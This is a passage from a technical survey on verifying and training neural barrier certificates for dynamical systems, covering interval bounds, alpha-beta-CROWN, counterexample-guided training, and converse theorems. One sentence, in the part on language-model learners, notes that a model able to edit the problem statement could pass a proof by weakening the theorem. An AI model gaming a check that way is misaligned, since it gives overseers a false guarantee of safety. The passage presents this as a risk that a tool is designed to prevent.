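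Intervals can also prove a candidate invalid when Ḃ is positive somewhere on B = 0, rather than only reaching 0 there. The flawed candidate from the section on training, B = x² + 1.2y² − 1, has Ḃ = −y(0.4x + 2.4y). On the box with x in [0.99, 1] and y in [−0.09, −0.08], the range of Ḃ is about [0.014, 0.019]. B is negative at the corner (0.99, −0.08) and positive at the corner (1, −0.09), so by continuity B = 0 somewhere on the segment between them, where Ḃ > 0. This proves that a counterexample exists without computing its exact coordinates and without the tolerance δ that a δ-complete solver needs.

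Suppose the state space is closed and bounded, and the ranges shrink to the true value as the boxes shrink. If a candidate satisfies condition 3, then Ḃ stays below some negative number on the whole boundary, so all sufficiently small boxes pass and the splitting ends. If Ḃ is positive at a boundary point in the interior of X, then B takes both signs nearby, and the argument above eventually refutes the candidate. The difficult case is when the largest value of Ḃ on the boundary is exactly 0. Candidates close to that case still get an answer, but only after a lot of splitting.

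### Candidates with room to spare

Candidates with a large margin are therefore better choices. Ratschan expects his polynomial candidates to satisfy the barrier conditions robustly because he maximises their slack on the simulation segments. He does the final check with RSolver, which adds interval constraint propagation to branch-and-bound.

Constraint propagation shrinks a box without splitting it. On the small box for the spring, B = 0 means that x² = 1 − xy − y². The right-hand side lies in [0.88, 1.11], so the interval for x shrinks from [0.9, 1.1] to [0.938, 1.054]. The discarded strips contain no boundary points, and the ranges on the remaining box are tighter.

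RSolver confirmed all eight of his certificates, the slowest in 0.41 seconds. In the largest example, with nine state variables, finding the candidate took more than 22 minutes and checking it took 0.01 seconds. These times are a poor guide to how long checking a network would take, because the certificates are very simple. In one three-variable example, the certificate is 0.128 − x₁ and the system has ẋ₁ = 1, so Ḃ is −1 everywhere and the dependency problem does not arise. The nine-variable certificate is also linear, and every coefficient except that of x₁ is smaller than 0.008 in absolute value.

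Interval methods can also search for the certificate itself. Ratschan compares his approach with a 2017 method by Djaballah and colleagues, which splits ranges of states and coefficients together. It tries the midpoint of each coefficient range as a guess for the certificate.

The spring shows how this can work. Let B = x² + pxy + y² − 1 with one unknown coefficient p. Then

Ḃ = −px² − pxy − (2 − p)y².

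If the user specifies 0 ≤ p ≤ 2, the first midpoint is p = 1, the valid certificate. For −1 ≤ p ≤ 1, the first midpoint is p = 0, the circle on which splitting never ends. Every candidate in the family has B = 0 and Ḃ = −p at (1, 0), so this state rules out all p ≤ 0. The midpoint of the remaining range, 0 < p ≤ 1, is p = 0.5, which is also a valid certificate.

Ratschan objects that the method is very fast when a guess is lucky and very slow otherwise. He adds that the 2017 paper does not list the barriers found, which makes comparison difficult. For networks, the main obstacle is the number of coefficients. A network with two inputs and one layer of ten neurons has 41 weights and constants, and halving each of their ranges once would produce about two trillion boxes. Neural methods instead use gradient descent to search for weights and split only the state space.

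### Straight-line bounds through a network

The simplest way to bound a network is to pass ranges forward from layer to layer. This suffers badly from the dependency problem, because every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs. Consider

F(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x in [−0.5, 0.5].

The first neuron lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic puts F in [0, 1.5]. The true range is [0.5, 1], because the two neurons rise together when x is positive.

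Linear bound propagation tracks this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the neuron's output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the ends of its graph over that interval. The output is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Tangents and chords provide the bounds for sines and other smooth functions.

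The verifier then works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound on the output, a neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line and one with a negative weight gets its upper line. In the example, x + 1 is always positive, so the first neuron equals x + 1. The second is at most 0.5x + 0.25. Therefore

F(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75 ≥ 0.5.

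For the upper bound, the second neuron is at least x, so F(x) ≤ 1. The lines give the exact range. This kind of backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, but the verifier must first find the input range of every neuron. It can do this by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

A barrier check also needs bounds on Ḃ. The chain rule writes ∇B as a product over the layers, and Ḃ multiplies that product by f, so the verifier has to bound products of varying quantities with straight lines. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

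xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

The upper ends of the ranges give a second lower bound in the same way, and two similar inequalities bound xy from above. All four are called McCormick bounds.

On the large box for the spring, the first inequality gives xy ≥ −0.5x + 0.5y + 0.25. Tangents give x² ≥ x − 0.25 and y² ≥ −0.5y − 0.0625. In the sum, y cancels:

x² + xy + y² ≥ 0.5x − 0.0625 ≥ 0.1875.

So Ḃ ≤ −0.1875, which is the true maximum, and the verifier can accept the box without splitting it. The bound depends on the choice of lines. With the same tangents but an equal mix of the two McCormick lower bounds, the upper bound on Ḃ would be 0.31, and the verifier would have to split the box.

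*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* uses this equal mix throughout and notes that it could be optimised. The paper extends linear bounds to the gradients of networks with tanh and other activations. For f, it uses a linear approximation at a point plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. It uses simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes and splits them along their longest edge. The condition on Ḃ usually depends on several variables together, so cuts parallel to the axes can be inefficient.

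Both works check a condition for control barrier functions. For a system without a control input, and in the sign convention used here, it reads

Ḃ ≤ −λB wherever B ≤ 0,

for some constant λ > 0. By the comparison argument from the first section, a trajectory that starts with B < 0 then never reaches B = 0. The condition applies to the whole safe region, so the verifier does not have to locate the boundary precisely. A box passes if B > 0 throughout it or Ḃ + λB ≤ 0 throughout it. The circle still gets stuck. Boxes just to the right of (1, 0) contain that point, where B is not positive, and also states where Ḃ + λB is positive.

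α,β-CROWN first uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bounds over the whole box, and starts splitting only if both fail. It can split the longest side or the side along which its linear bound varies most. Graphics processors handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the time runs out first, the result is "unknown", which leaves the candidate neither proved nor refuted.

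The 2025 paper's method needed between 1,432 and about three million regions to verify the six networks, and on the smallest problem it was hundreds of times faster than dReal. Most of the splitting was where B or the slack in the condition on Ḃ was close to zero, so thin margins still require a lot of splitting even with much better bounds.

### Following the boundary of a ReLU network

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so it doesn't have to be bounded there. The task is to find the regions that the boundary B = 0 crosses. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* uses intervals only to find the first such region.

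The method picks one state where B is negative and one where it is positive, then repeatedly halves the segment between them, keeping the half whose ends have opposite signs. When the segment is very short, the method encloses it in a small box and computes the range of each neuron's input over that box. A neuron is on if its range is entirely positive and off if it is entirely negative. The method then tries on/off combinations of the few undecided neurons until it finds a region that the boundary crosses.

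From there it moves to neighbouring regions. A linear program determines whether the boundary crosses a given face of the region. If it does, the region on the other side is added to the list. The search ends when it finds no new regions. It is guaranteed to find every region the boundary crosses only if the boundary is connected.

In each region the gradient is a fixed vector w, and trajectories that start in the set B ≤ 0 stay there exactly when w·f(x) ≤ 0 on the boundary in every region. The inequality does not have to be strict, because a linear function that crosses zero has a nonzero gradient, which rules out the flat spot that made x³ a false certificate. The equivalence also assumes that f is locally Lipschitz and that B = 0 only on the edge of the safe region, not across flat areas or at isolated points.

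The diamond B = |x| + |y| − 1 takes four ReLU neurons, and its regions are the four quadrants. Where x and y are both positive, w = (1, 1) and Ḃ = y − x − y = −x, which is never positive. Where x is positive and y is negative, w = (1, −1) and Ḃ = x + 2y. A linear program over this side of the diamond finds the maximum, Ḃ = 1 at (1, 0). The candidate is therefore invalid for the spring, because the weight is at rest at that point and the spring pulls it back, so its velocity becomes negative and the state leaves the diamond.

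If f is linear, as it is here, linear programs give a conclusive answer for every region. For other systems, the method first runs a numerical optimiser, which can refute the candidate but might miss the true maximum. If the optimiser finds no violation, dReal checks each region, but a δ-sat answer is inconclusive.

The earlier exact method of Zhang and colleagues also examined combinations of regions that meet at a kink. When n regions share a point, there can be 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, whereas the newer condition examines at most n regions. The number of regions still grows quickly with the size of the network and the system. The newer method took more than eight hours on a system with six state variables and a network with two layers of 12 neurons.

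### Training on sets instead of points

All these verifiers run after training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead include the bounds in the loss, so that gradient descent adjusts the network until the bounds themselves prove the barrier conditions.

They represent sets of states as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator per axis. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, and quantities that share a factor βᵢ keep their connection, so x − x gives exactly 0. Activation functions and products need an enclosure, which introduces extra generators for the error.

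On the small box for the spring, x = 1 + 0.1β₁ and y = 0.1β₂. Applying their rule for products to the gradient (2x + y, x + 2y) and the vector field (y, −x − y) puts Ḃ in [−1.55, −0.45]. This is narrower than the [−1.79, −0.33] from interval arithmetic for the same product, but still much wider than the true range, because the rule treats the terms of the product as independent.

In each round of training, the method first encloses the boundary. It splits the state space and discards pieces where B cannot be 0, as in branch-and-bound, and it also trims the pieces that remain. On the small box,

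B = 0.2β₁ + 0.1β₂ + 0.01(β₁² + β₁β₂ + β₂²).

The last term is at most 0.03 in absolute value, so B can be 0 only where |0.2β₁ + 0.1β₂| ≤ 0.03. This strip covers 15% of the box, and the method can ignore the rest. Otherwise, the loss would penalise states far from the boundary, where condition 3 does not apply.

The loss then has three parts, with a small ε > 0:

- max(0, upper end of B on X₀)
- max(0, ε − lower end of B on Xᵤ)
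- the sum of max(0, ε + upper end of Ḃ) over all pieces that enclose the boundary

If the loss is zero, the upper bound on B over the initial set is at most 0, the lower bound over the unsafe set is at least ε, and Ḃ is at most −ε on every piece. The pieces cover the whole boundary, so all three barrier conditions hold and no separate verifier has to run afterward.

Interval analysis is sound when the computed ranges are rounded outward. Kranzlmüller and colleagues are therefore too broad in describing earlier constructions, including those based on interval analysis, as unsound because they rely on numerical computation. The zonotope method needs the same care with rounding if a zero loss is to count as a proof.

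Other researchers also train with losses that guarantee a valid certificate when they reach zero. Li and colleagues suggest including the bounds of α,β-CROWN, which are differentiable, in the training loss when learning controllers together with certificates. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) extends the corner argument for monotone systems to networks of subsystems. It trains a separate monotone function for each subsystem, and if every loss reaches zero, the sum of these functions is a barrier certificate for the whole system.

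### What a positive loss means

None of these methods guarantees that training will bring the loss to zero. The algorithm of Kranzlmüller and colleagues repeats while the loss is positive, so without a limit it could run forever. Loose bounds can also keep the loss positive when the network is already valid. For example, interval arithmetic on the unsafe strip as a single box gives a lower bound of −2.75 for the spring's valid certificate B, although the true minimum there is 0.6875, so the loss would be positive. Splitting the strip would fix this, as would training toward a function that is easier to bound.

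They tested the effect of these choices by training three kinds of network on three systems with four settings for enclosing the boundary. They ran each combination ten times, stopping after 10,000 rounds of training. On a system with an exponential and a sine, no network succeeded with either of the two coarsest settings. With a finer setting, the deepest network succeeded in nine of ten runs, while a purely linear network never did. The failures therefore had at least two causes, overly loose bounds and overly simple networks.

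A larger network can succeed less often. On a linear system with four variables, the purely linear network succeeded in every run, but the deepest network succeeded in only 30 to 50% of runs, depending on the setting. The deepest network can closely approximate a linear function, so it probably doesn't fail for lack of expressive power. Its bounds are looser and its weights are harder to train. For their main experiments, Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network and the splitting separately for each system, and every run succeeded.

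Checking also still takes computation in every round of training, because the boundary has to be enclosed again. Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of pieces, the time per round grows only polynomially with the number of variables and neurons. However, splitting along every axis makes the number of pieces grow exponentially with the number of variables. For their systems with eight and nine variables, they split along only two axes, which worked because the single-layer linear networks they used there were simple enough.

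A positive loss also provides less information than a failed check by an SMT solver. It shows which sets have bounds that are too weak, but not whether any state in them breaks a condition. Gradient descent can still use the loss to adjust the weights, but a learner that trains on individual states needs a counterexample.

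## Feeding counterexamples back into training

When the verifier refutes a candidate, it returns a state where a barrier condition fails, and the loop adds that state to the training samples and retrains the network. The number of rounds needed depends on how much information the loop extracts from each counterexample and how much the network changes in response.

### The loop

Peruffo and colleagues run the loop as follows:

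1. Initialise the network and draw random samples from X₀, Xᵤ and X.
2. Train the network on the samples until the loss settles.
3. Write B and Ḃ out as formulas.
4. Ask the solver for a state that violates a barrier condition.
5. If no such state exists, return B as a proved barrier certificate.
6. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the samples and go back to step 2.

The samples form three batches, one for each condition, and a counterexample joins the batch for the condition it violates. Training then continues from the current weights. The loop ends when a proof succeeds or a time limit is reached. According to Peruffo and colleagues, the 2020 method of Zhao, Zeng and colleagues instead started training again on the same data after a failed check, so the next attempt made no use of the failure.

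### From program sketches to certificates

The loop comes from program synthesis. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let programmers write a "sketch", a program with holes that a computer then filled so that the program met its specification on every input. They used two SAT solvers, programs that find solutions to formulas in true/false variables. One proposed values for the holes that worked on a small set of inputs. The other looked for an input on which those values failed, and the loop added this input to the set. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (2008), Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík generalised the algorithm and called it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

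In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) illustrates the loop with a sketch that multiplies its input x by an unknown constant and must return x + x. If the first input is 0, every constant works, and the solver might propose 5. The check fails at x = 1, and 2 is the only constant that works on both inputs. Solar-Lezama's "bounded observation hypothesis" is that a few well-chosen inputs determine the answer for most sketches. For one sketch of the AES cipher, the loop found more than a thousand 32-bit constants after 600 candidates. The hypothesis fails for a sketch that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the sum in a table whose entries the solver must fill in. Each input determines only one entry, and the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs.

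Peruffo and colleagues took inspiration from work that used counterexamples to search for control Lyapunov functions, which prove that some choice of control inputs can stabilise a system. Finding a barrier certificate has the same logical form as completing a program sketch, with network weights in place of the holes and states in place of the inputs, but two guarantees no longer hold. The original loop must end because a finite program has finitely many inputs, whereas a barrier certificate has to hold at infinitely many states. The SAT solver in the original loop also either finds a candidate that is correct on all earlier counterexamples or reports that none exists. Gradient descent only lowers a loss, so a new network may still fail at a state the verifier returned in an earlier round.

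### What one point rules out

The flawed candidate for the spring can show how much a single counterexample contributes. Suppose the learner can adjust one weight, a, in

B = x² + a·xy + 1.2y² − 1,

and starts from a = 0, the flawed candidate. The Lie derivative is

Ḃ = −ax² − (0.4 + a)xy − (2.4 − a)y².

All three barrier conditions hold when a is between about 0.0184 and 1.63. Below this range, Ḃ is zero or positive somewhere on the boundary. Above it, the ellipse extends into the unsafe strip.

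The exact counterexample from the section on SMT solvers was (479/481, −40/481), or roughly (0.996, −0.083). It lies on the boundary only when a = 0. For any other value, the term a·xy moves the boundary off the point, so condition 3 no longer applies there. Taken literally, this counterexample rules out a single value of a, much like an input to the addition table.

The belt |B| ≤ 0.1 makes the point more useful because the loss still includes Ḃ there after the boundary moves. Making Ḃ negative at the point requires a > 0.0183. A value of a below −1.21 would also remove the penalty, by pushing the point out of the belt, but it would make the candidate far worse. It is therefore safer to keep a counterexample in the belt term of the loss whatever value B takes there.

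The solver may return any counterexample, and some are less informative than others. At (1, 0), the flawed candidate has Ḃ = 0, which violates the strict condition. Fixing the violation at this point requires only a > 0, so a learner could move to a = 0.001 and produce another candidate that the solver refutes. A single counterexample also has little effect on a loss averaged over many samples. Among 501 samples, a violation of 0.0165 adds about 0.00003 to a loss that penalises positive Ḃ.

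### Getting more from each counterexample

One could get more counterexamples from the solver by requiring each new one to differ from those already found. Peruffo and colleagues point out that this takes a separate, computationally demanding solver call for each point. The query also allows a new point to lie right next to an old one.

They instead scatter random points around the counterexample. B and Ḃ are continuous, so nearby states are likely to violate the condition too. In the example, every state within 0.08 of (0.996, −0.083) has a positive Ḃ at a = 0. Twenty points within 0.04 would all lie in the belt and give the violation about twenty times as much weight in the loss.

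From each point in the cloud, Peruffo and colleagues take gradient steps toward a larger violation. The steps increase B for points in the initial set, decrease it for points in the unsafe set, and increase Ḃ for points near the boundary. From (1, 0), these steps lead to states where y is about −x/12, and the requirement rises from a > 0 to a > 0.0183. The steps must stop before they leave the belt, because Ḃ keeps growing along the line y = −x/12 as the state moves outward, into a region where condition 3 does not apply.

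Some of the added points may be spurious. Peruffo and colleagues accept this because such points can make the next candidate more robust, although they may also lead to extra rounds.

Ratschan's algorithm adds a piece of trajectory instead of a cloud of points. It first uses a numerical optimiser to look for the state with the strongest violation. On the boundary, it measures this by the angle between ∇B and f, so neither the scale of B nor the speed of the system affects the choice. It then simulates the system forward from that state for as long as B rises, and backward for as long as B falls. For a violation in the initial set it simulates only forward, and for one in the unsafe set only backward.

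For the flawed candidate, this gives a segment from s = (0.9995, 0) to s′ = (0.984, −0.164), the same one that refuted it in the section on training. Every valid certificate must satisfy B(s) > 0 or B(s′) < 0. Since y = 0 at s, B(s) is about −0.001 for every a, so B(s′) < 0 must hold, which requires a > 0.0063.

| Feedback on the candidate a = 0 | Values of a ruled out |
|---|---|
| Exact counterexample near (0.996, −0.083), condition 3 only | 0 |
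| The point (1, 0), condition 3 only | all a ≤ 0 |
| The point (0.996, −0.083), checked while in the belt | about −1.21 to 0.0183 |
| Segment from (0.9995, 0) to (0.984, −0.164) | all a up to about 0.0063 |

The belt gives the tighter lower limit here, but strongly negative values can get around it. The segment prevents this. It also never rules out a valid certificate, unlike a belt sample, which can.

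### How far to move

None of this feedback confines a to the valid range, so the result depends on which of the remaining values the learner chooses. Suppose the loss penalises the counterexample only while Ḃ is positive there. Training may then stop as soon as the penalty disappears, for instance at a = 0.01833. The verifier refutes this candidate near (0.996, −0.0875), where Ḃ is about 0.00004. The new counterexample requires a > 0.01837. If the learner stops at 0.01838, the candidate is valid, but Ḃ on the boundary comes within about 0.000006 of zero. That margin is only about six times the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ that Peruffo and colleagues use in dReal.

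Sampling more densely around the counterexample does not solve this problem, because even including every nearby state would only push the learner to the edge of the valid range. Searching for the worst violation does not solve it either, because the next candidate may fail at a different state from the one where the old candidate is worst.

Ratschan argues that the loop does not work with arbitrary choices, because there are uncountably many candidates and removing one at a time makes too little progress. He therefore pays as much attention to choosing the candidate as to choosing the counterexample, and picks the most central candidate that is consistent with the data.

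Ratschan finds this candidate by maximising the smallest slack in the sampled inequalities, which after normalisation equals the distance from the coefficients to the nearest limit. This gives the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of allowed coefficients. Because this candidate is far from every known limit, it has a better chance of satisfying the conditions that no sample has tested. If it fails, the counterexample adds a constraint that cuts into the middle of the set and should remove many other bad candidates.

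With one coefficient, the centre is the midpoint of an interval. Suppose the data include the unsafe states (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1). Requiring B > 0 at both restricts a to the range from −1.633 to 1.633, whose midpoint is 0, the flawed candidate. The counterexample raises the lower limit to 0.0183, which moves the midpoint to 0.826. This value is valid with wide margins, so one round of retraining is enough. B is at most −0.61 on the initial disc and at least 0.93 on the unsafe strip, and Ḃ is at most −0.68 on the boundary.

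The advantage is less certain with many coefficients. The largest ball can lie near one end of a long, thin set, and a cut through the ball's centre may then remove only a small part of the set. Ratschan presents the benefit of central candidates as a working assumption. The output of a network with hidden layers is also not linear in its weights, so finding the centre no longer reduces to solving linear inequalities.

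Adding a tolerance to the loss is a cruder way to get a similar effect. If the loss penalises the counterexample until Ḃ ≤ −0.1, the learner has to move to a ≈ 0.13. This candidate is also valid, and Ḃ stays below −0.09 on its boundary. The tolerance must suit the scale of B, but it requires no extra computation.

### Quick searches first, a proof at the end

Calling an SMT solver in every round is slow, and especially wasteful early on, when candidates have large, obvious flaws that a numerical search can find much faster. Ratschan's optimiser starts from 16 random points, and the loop continues until the optimiser finds no violation. His interval solver checks the candidate rigorously only after that.

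Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use the same division of labour on larger networks. Their work concerns Lyapunov functions V, which must decrease along trajectories throughout a region around an equilibrium, and they train a controller at the same time. They search for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, a standard attack on neural networks that moves a batch of points step by step toward a violation while keeping them within given limits. The attack maximises the smallest of three quantities:

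V̇(x), V(x) − c′ and c − V(x).

This minimum is positive only where V is rising and lies between c′ and c. For a barrier certificate, the corresponding objective would be the smaller of Ḃ and β − |B|, which would also keep the points from drifting out of the belt. When the attack has found no counterexamples for a set number of steps, training ends and α,β-CROWN attempts a proof.

An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that the certificate is valid. On a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, even after prolonged training, Li and colleagues often found more counterexamples by running the attack longer and from more starting points. This kind of loop therefore still needs a final proof, and training should resume if that proof fails.

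Li and colleagues also report that, without a good starting point, the learner in counterexample-guided training cannot easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. In their tests on a cartpole and a planar quadrotor, training on counterexamples from the outset produced no controller that passed even a check on simulated trajectories. They therefore begin with a stage that uses no counterexamples and trains on a balanced mix of states inside and outside the estimated region of stability. A second stage corrects the remaining violations. It penalizes large changes to V near the equilibrium and near the edge of the training region, so that local repairs do not undo V's overall shape.

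It is unclear how far this finding carries over to barrier certificates. A badly initialised controller may fail to stabilise the system, in which case no Lyapunov function exists and training V alone cannot remove the counterexamples. In the barrier problem for a fixed system, f does not change, but a network that starts with the wrong overall shape could plausibly run into similar trouble, because each counterexample corrects it only locally. Training first on ordinary samples, as Peruffo and colleagues do, reduces that risk.

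### FOSSIL and SynNBC

*FOSSIL* (2021) turned the loop into a general software tool for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates*, by Edwards, Abate and colleagues, describes the two components the tool adds to the learner and verifier. A translator converts the trained network into formulas for the solver, and a consolidator expands each counterexample with the cloud and the gradient steps described above. Because the parts are separate, a user can change the activation functions or switch from Z3 to dReal without redesigning the loop.

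*Fossil 2.0* (2026) adds controllers and discrete-time systems. When the learner also trains a controller, it can respond to a counterexample by changing the system's motion f, the certificate B or both. Edwards and colleagues normally count a run as a failure if it has not succeeded after 25 rounds, or 100 for some properties that need two certificate functions. A failed run does not show whether the system is safe.

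SynNBC, described by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2023) in *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*, keeps the learner but replaces the SMT solver. It gives the network a special structure that turns the search for a counterexample into a polynomial optimisation problem. The search aims for the "optimal counterexample" instead of an arbitrary violation. To prove that a candidate is valid, SynNBC tests whether a set of linear matrix inequalities has a solution, which is the kind of convex problem behind the sum-of-squares method from the first section.

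For the spring with a = 1, which is in the valid range, a proof of condition 3 could look like this:

−Ḃ = 0.5·B + 0.5·(x + 0.9y)² + 0.395y² + 0.5.

Wherever B = 0, the right-hand side is at least 0.5, so Ḃ ≤ −0.5. The solver has to find the multiplier 0.5 in front of B and the coefficients of the squares. When *a* is fixed, these unknowns enter the identity linearly. If the solver had to find *a* as well, the identity would contain the product of *a* and the multiplier, and the problem would no longer be convex. Using the network to fix B first keeps the problem convex. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, extends the approach to systems with discrete jumps.

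Peruffo and colleagues had tried the opposite arrangement, in which sum-of-squares programs proposed candidates and Z3 checked them, and concluded that it was hardly workable inside a loop. SynNBC uses each method for the task it suits better. However, a valid polynomial may have no sum-of-squares proof of the chosen degree, so a failed test does not show that the candidate is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe SynNBC as formally sound, but as with earlier sum-of-squares certificates, a strict guarantee also requires an exact check of the result.

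Other work replaces the learner with a language model. In *BarrierBench* (2025), the model proposes a formula for B, and the verifier returns the violated conditions and counterexamples. The system also records earlier attempts for the model to use. A language model can rewrite the whole formula in response to one counterexample, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed network. However, a model that can edit the problem statement could make a proof succeed by weakening what it proves. *LLM2Cert* therefore fixes the theorem before the search starts and lets the loop change only the candidate and the proof.

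## When a safe system has a certificate that a network can express

The counterexample loop can succeed only if the system has a barrier certificate and the chosen network can represent one. Some safe systems have no certificate, and even when one exists, the network may be unable to represent it.

### Safe systems without a certificate

Without friction, the spring follows ẋ = y and ẏ = −x. Every trajectory then circles the origin at a constant distance, so one that starts in the initial disc of radius 0.5 never reaches the strip x ≥ 1.5. Yet the system has no barrier certificate B that satisfies the strict condition 3. Along the x-axis, B goes from at most 0 at x = 0.5 to a positive value at x = 1.5, so it is 0 somewhere between. By condition 3, B is positive just before the trajectory through that point reaches it and negative just after. Because the trajectory is a circle, it returns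 to the point, so B must rise through zero along the way, and condition 3 forbids this.

The non-strict versions do accept a certificate here, since B = x² + y² − 1 has Ḃ = 0 everywhere. They fail on other safe systems, such as ẋ = x² with initial set [−2, −1] and unsafe set [1, 2]. This system is safe because a state below zero approaches 0 without reaching it. But Ḃ = B′(x)·x², so if Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere, B never increases with x. Then B(1) ≤ B(−1) ≤ 0, but B must be positive at 1 because 1 is unsafe.

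Ratschan credits Taly and Tiwari (2009), in *Deductive Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, with an example of a safe system that has no barrier certificate. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give one that defeats more versions of the condition. In polar coordinates it is

ṙ = r²·sin²(1/r),  θ̇ = 1.

The initial set is the origin alone, and every other state is unsafe. The origin is an equilibrium, so the system is safe. Around it lie infinitely many circular trajectories, with radii 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, and between neighbouring circles the state spirals outward from the smaller to the larger. If B is continuous and never increases along trajectories, its value on each circle is at most its value on the next smaller one. The circles shrink to the origin, so B on the largest circle is at most B(0) ≤ 0, although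 that circle is unsafe. (Maghenem and Sanfelice call this vector field smooth, but its derivative is discontinuous at the origin. Replacing r² with e^(−1/r²) makes it smooth and leaves the argument intact.)

The table gives a certificate for each system and version of the condition, where one exists.

| Condition on Ḃ | Spring without friction | ẋ = x² on [−2, 2] | Circles around the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
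| Ḃ < 0 where B = 0 | none | none | none |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 and ∇B ≠ 0 where B = 0 | x² + y² − 1 | x | none |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere | x² + y² − 1 | none | none |
| Ḃ ≤ λB everywhere, for a fixed λ | x² + y² − 1, λ = 0 | max(0, x)², λ = 4 | r², λ = 2 |

The last row shows that even the third system has a certificate if the condition is loose enough. But the strict condition is the one that matters for neural certificates, because none of the certificates in the table has any slack at the edge of its safe region, and a network that reproduces one with a tiny error may be invalid.

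### Robustly safe systems

All three systems become unsafe under arbitrarily small disturbances. A trace of negative friction turns the spring's circles into outward spirals, and adding any ε > 0 to x² carries the state past zero. Ratschan excludes such cases. He calls a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no trajectory from X₀ reaches Xᵤ even when a disturbance of size up to ε, possibly varying over time, is added to f. His theorem states that a robustly safe system with smooth f has a strict barrier certificate if two further conditions hold:

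- The set of states outside Xᵤ is bounded.
- The closures of X₀ and Xᵤ (the sets together with their edges) are disjoint.

The spring with friction meets these conditions if states outside the square also count as unsafe. On the boundary of its certificate B = x² + xy + y² − 1, Ḃ = −1 and ∇B has length at most √6, so a disturbance smaller than 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 cannot make B rise through zero. The same calculation works for any strict certificate whose boundary is closed and bounded, so in that setting robust safety is necessary as well as sufficient.

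Ratschan's proof builds the certificate from the time at which a trajectory crosses the boundary of a set V. Let V be the set of all states that disturbed trajectories from X₀ can reach. V contains X₀ and is disjoint from Xᵤ, and no disturbed trajectory leaves it. An undisturbed trajectory can meet the boundary of V only once. If it met the boundary twice, a small disturbance could steer a state from just inside V onto the trajectory near the first meeting, then to just outside V near the second.

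In the sign convention used here, let T(x) be the time until the trajectory from x crosses the edge of V, counted as negative if it has already crossed. T is positive outside V and negative inside, and it falls at a rate of exactly 1 along every trajectory. For example, let ẋ = −x, with initial set [−0.1, 0.1] and unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.2. Disturbances of up to 0.15 can push the state anywhere in (−0.15, 0.15), and solving |x|·e^(−t) = 0.15 gives

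T(x) = ln(|x|/0.15).

This is at most −0.41 on the initial set and at least 0.29 on the unsafe set.

T is defined only for states whose trajectories cross the edge at some time, which excludes x = 0 in the example. It also need not be differentiable. Robustness makes T continuous near the edge, by an argument like the one for a single crossing. A 1969 theorem by Wilson then gives a smooth function that stays close to T and falls at nearly the same rate. Farther from the edge, Ratschan blends this function into a positive constant outside V and a negative one inside.

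*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) identifies a gap in Ratschan's proof, which assumes without argument that the edge of V cannot lie in the unsafe set. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the example is still robustly safe because the state approaches 0.2 without reaching it. But the edge of V now lies in the unsafe set, so T = 0 there, although condition 2 requires a positive value. (This corrects an apparent misprint in Liu's example.)

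The theorem still holds if the construction uses a slightly smaller ε. Shortly after the start, trajectories are still close to X₀ and so away from Xᵤ. Later, by a lemma of Liu's, every state close enough to one reached with the smaller disturbance is reachable with the larger one, and so lies outside Xᵤ. The smaller V is therefore a positive distance from Xᵤ.

### Other converse theorems

Ratschan's result belongs to a series of converse theorems, which derive a certificate from safety. In the earliest, Prajna and Rantzer assume that X, X₀ and Xᵤ are closed and bounded and that some function falls strictly along trajectories at every state in X. Under these assumptions, the system is safe exactly when there is a B with Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere. They prove this by duality. If no such B exists, "mass" flows steadily along trajectories from X₀ to Xᵤ, so some trajectory is unsafe.

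Prajna and Rantzer's assumption rules out any equilibrium in X, because the state does not change there. It therefore excludes the spring, even though the spring has a certificate. They thought that removing the assumption would presumably take a different proof technique. It cannot simply be dropped, because the system ẋ = x² meets all their other assumptions and has no certificate of the kind they seek.

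Wisniewski and Sloth introduced robustness to the subject in 2016, but only for Morse–Smale systems, whose long-run behaviour consists of finitely many equilibria and periodic orbits in an arrangement that persists under small changes to f. Ratschan removed the restriction to Morse–Smale systems.

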